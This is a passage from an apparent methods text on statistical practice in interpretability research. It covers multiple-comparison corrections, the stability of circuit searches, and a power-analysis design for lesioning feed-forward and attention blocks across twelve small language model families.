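If a lesion has no effect on any of 21 symptoms, a threshold of .05 for each will still produce about one false positive on average. Holm's method prevents this by comparing the smallest p-value with .05/21, the next smallest with .05/20, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Roll and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. The library *evalci* (2026) applies either method to all pairwise comparisons between models.

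Corrections also raise the minimum number of families. A sign-flip test on a single symptom needs ten families to pass Holm's first threshold of .0024, compared with six for an uncorrected test. It is more efficient to choose one symptom, or one summary of the whole profile, before collecting the data.

Researchers who screen components run far more tests. Among 1,000 attention heads with no role in a task, about 50 will appear to have one at the .05 level. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls on statisticians to develop methods for testing thousands of neurons at once. Until such methods exist, the simplest safeguard is to test the selected components on fresh prompts.

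A researcher who tries several versions of an analysis and reports only the clearest has made many comparisons without reporting or correcting for them. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) lists eight choices in a typical search for a circuit, including the scoring goal, the kind of lesion, the size threshold and the wording of the prompts. Two options for each choice would give 256 versions of the same analysis. The circuits varied considerably between reasonable versions, although less than random circuits of the same size.

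*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends repeating a circuit search on at least 100 resamples of the data to show how much of the circuit depends on the particular prompts. As a rough guide, it suggests calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index between the circuits found is above 0.8.

### A design for small models

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether feed-forward damage makes meaning unclear more often than attention damage does in model families that Roll and colleagues didn't test. The plan below would require 16,800 responses, about 15% of the number they collected.

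The study needs twelve new families, with one model from each. Llama, Gemma and OLMo can't count towards the twelve because the prediction came from results on them, but they are suitable for a pilot. GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Phi, Falcon, Mistral and DeepSeek would provide seven, and lines such as IBM's Granite and Hugging Face's SmolLM could fill some of the other five places. The researcher should use the smallest suitable model from each family, and it should be a base model because some families have no official tuned version.

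The comparison needs a lesion that can be applied to every model. GPT-2 and Pythia have no gate matrix, so the researcher would instead weaken a whole feed-forward block by multiplying its output by a fixed factor. The factor should be just small enough to produce a set KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the lesioned and intact models. The researcher would then weaken the attention block in the same layer until it causes the same divergence. This avoids random masks and makes the two lesions comparable in strength, at least by this measure. Layers at about 10, 30 and 50% of each model's depth would be sensible, since lesions in later layers had little effect. The pilot would show what level of divergence both kinds of block can produce.

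The prompts should also be new. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should use a fresh sample of test materials, and often a larger one, so that the result doesn't depend on quirks of the original set. Two hundred varied sentence openings, such as "My first job was", would suit base models better than direct requests.

To see whether 200 prompts are enough, suppose unclear meaning is on average 5 percentage points more common after feed-forward damage, and this difference has a standard deviation of 3 points between families. For each family to show the predicted direction with probability 0.9, its measured difference needs a standard error of about 2.5 points. If the symptom appears in 20% of responses after feed-forward damage and 15% after the other lesion, reaching that standard error takes about 460 independent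 pairs of responses. Testing 200 prompts in three layers gives 600 pairs, which is enough if results for the same prompt in different layers correlate at no more than about 0.15.

Each family then contributes 200 responses without a lesion and 1,200 with one. The main test counts the families that match the prediction and succeeds if at least ten of the twelve do. Its power is 0.89 under these assumptions, but falls to about 0.36 if the true difference is only 2.5 points. The pilot should therefore come before deciding how many prompts to use. Card and colleagues recommend simulating the whole experiment many times with plausible values and counting how often the planned test succeeds, which would also show how much the result depends on each guess.

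Scoring errors can reduce power further. A scorer that misses half the cases of unclear meaning roughly halves the measured difference, so the study would need more than twice as many responses to keep the same power. Checking two scorers from different companies against human labels for a few hundred responses would show whether this is a problem.

Researchers can easily add minimal pairs. For each grammatical contrast, 30 templates with 20 pairs each give 600 pairs, equivalent to about 310 independent pairs if those from the same template correlate at 0.05. That is enough to detect a 5-point drop in a single family when 10% of pairs change outcome. If families vary as much as the seven BLiMP models did, a study of twelve families could detect an average drop of about 6 points.

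The researcher should write down the prediction, the main test and the rules for excluding models before generating any text. The researcher can then test other symptoms and layers as secondary analyses, using Holm's correction, and estimate the size of the difference with a crossed random-effects model.

If nine families agree, the p-value is .15 and the result is inconclusive. If ten agree, the result is significant, but the 95% interval for the share of all families that would agree is still 52 to 98%. Anyone who needs to know how a particular new model will respond should therefore lesion that model too.
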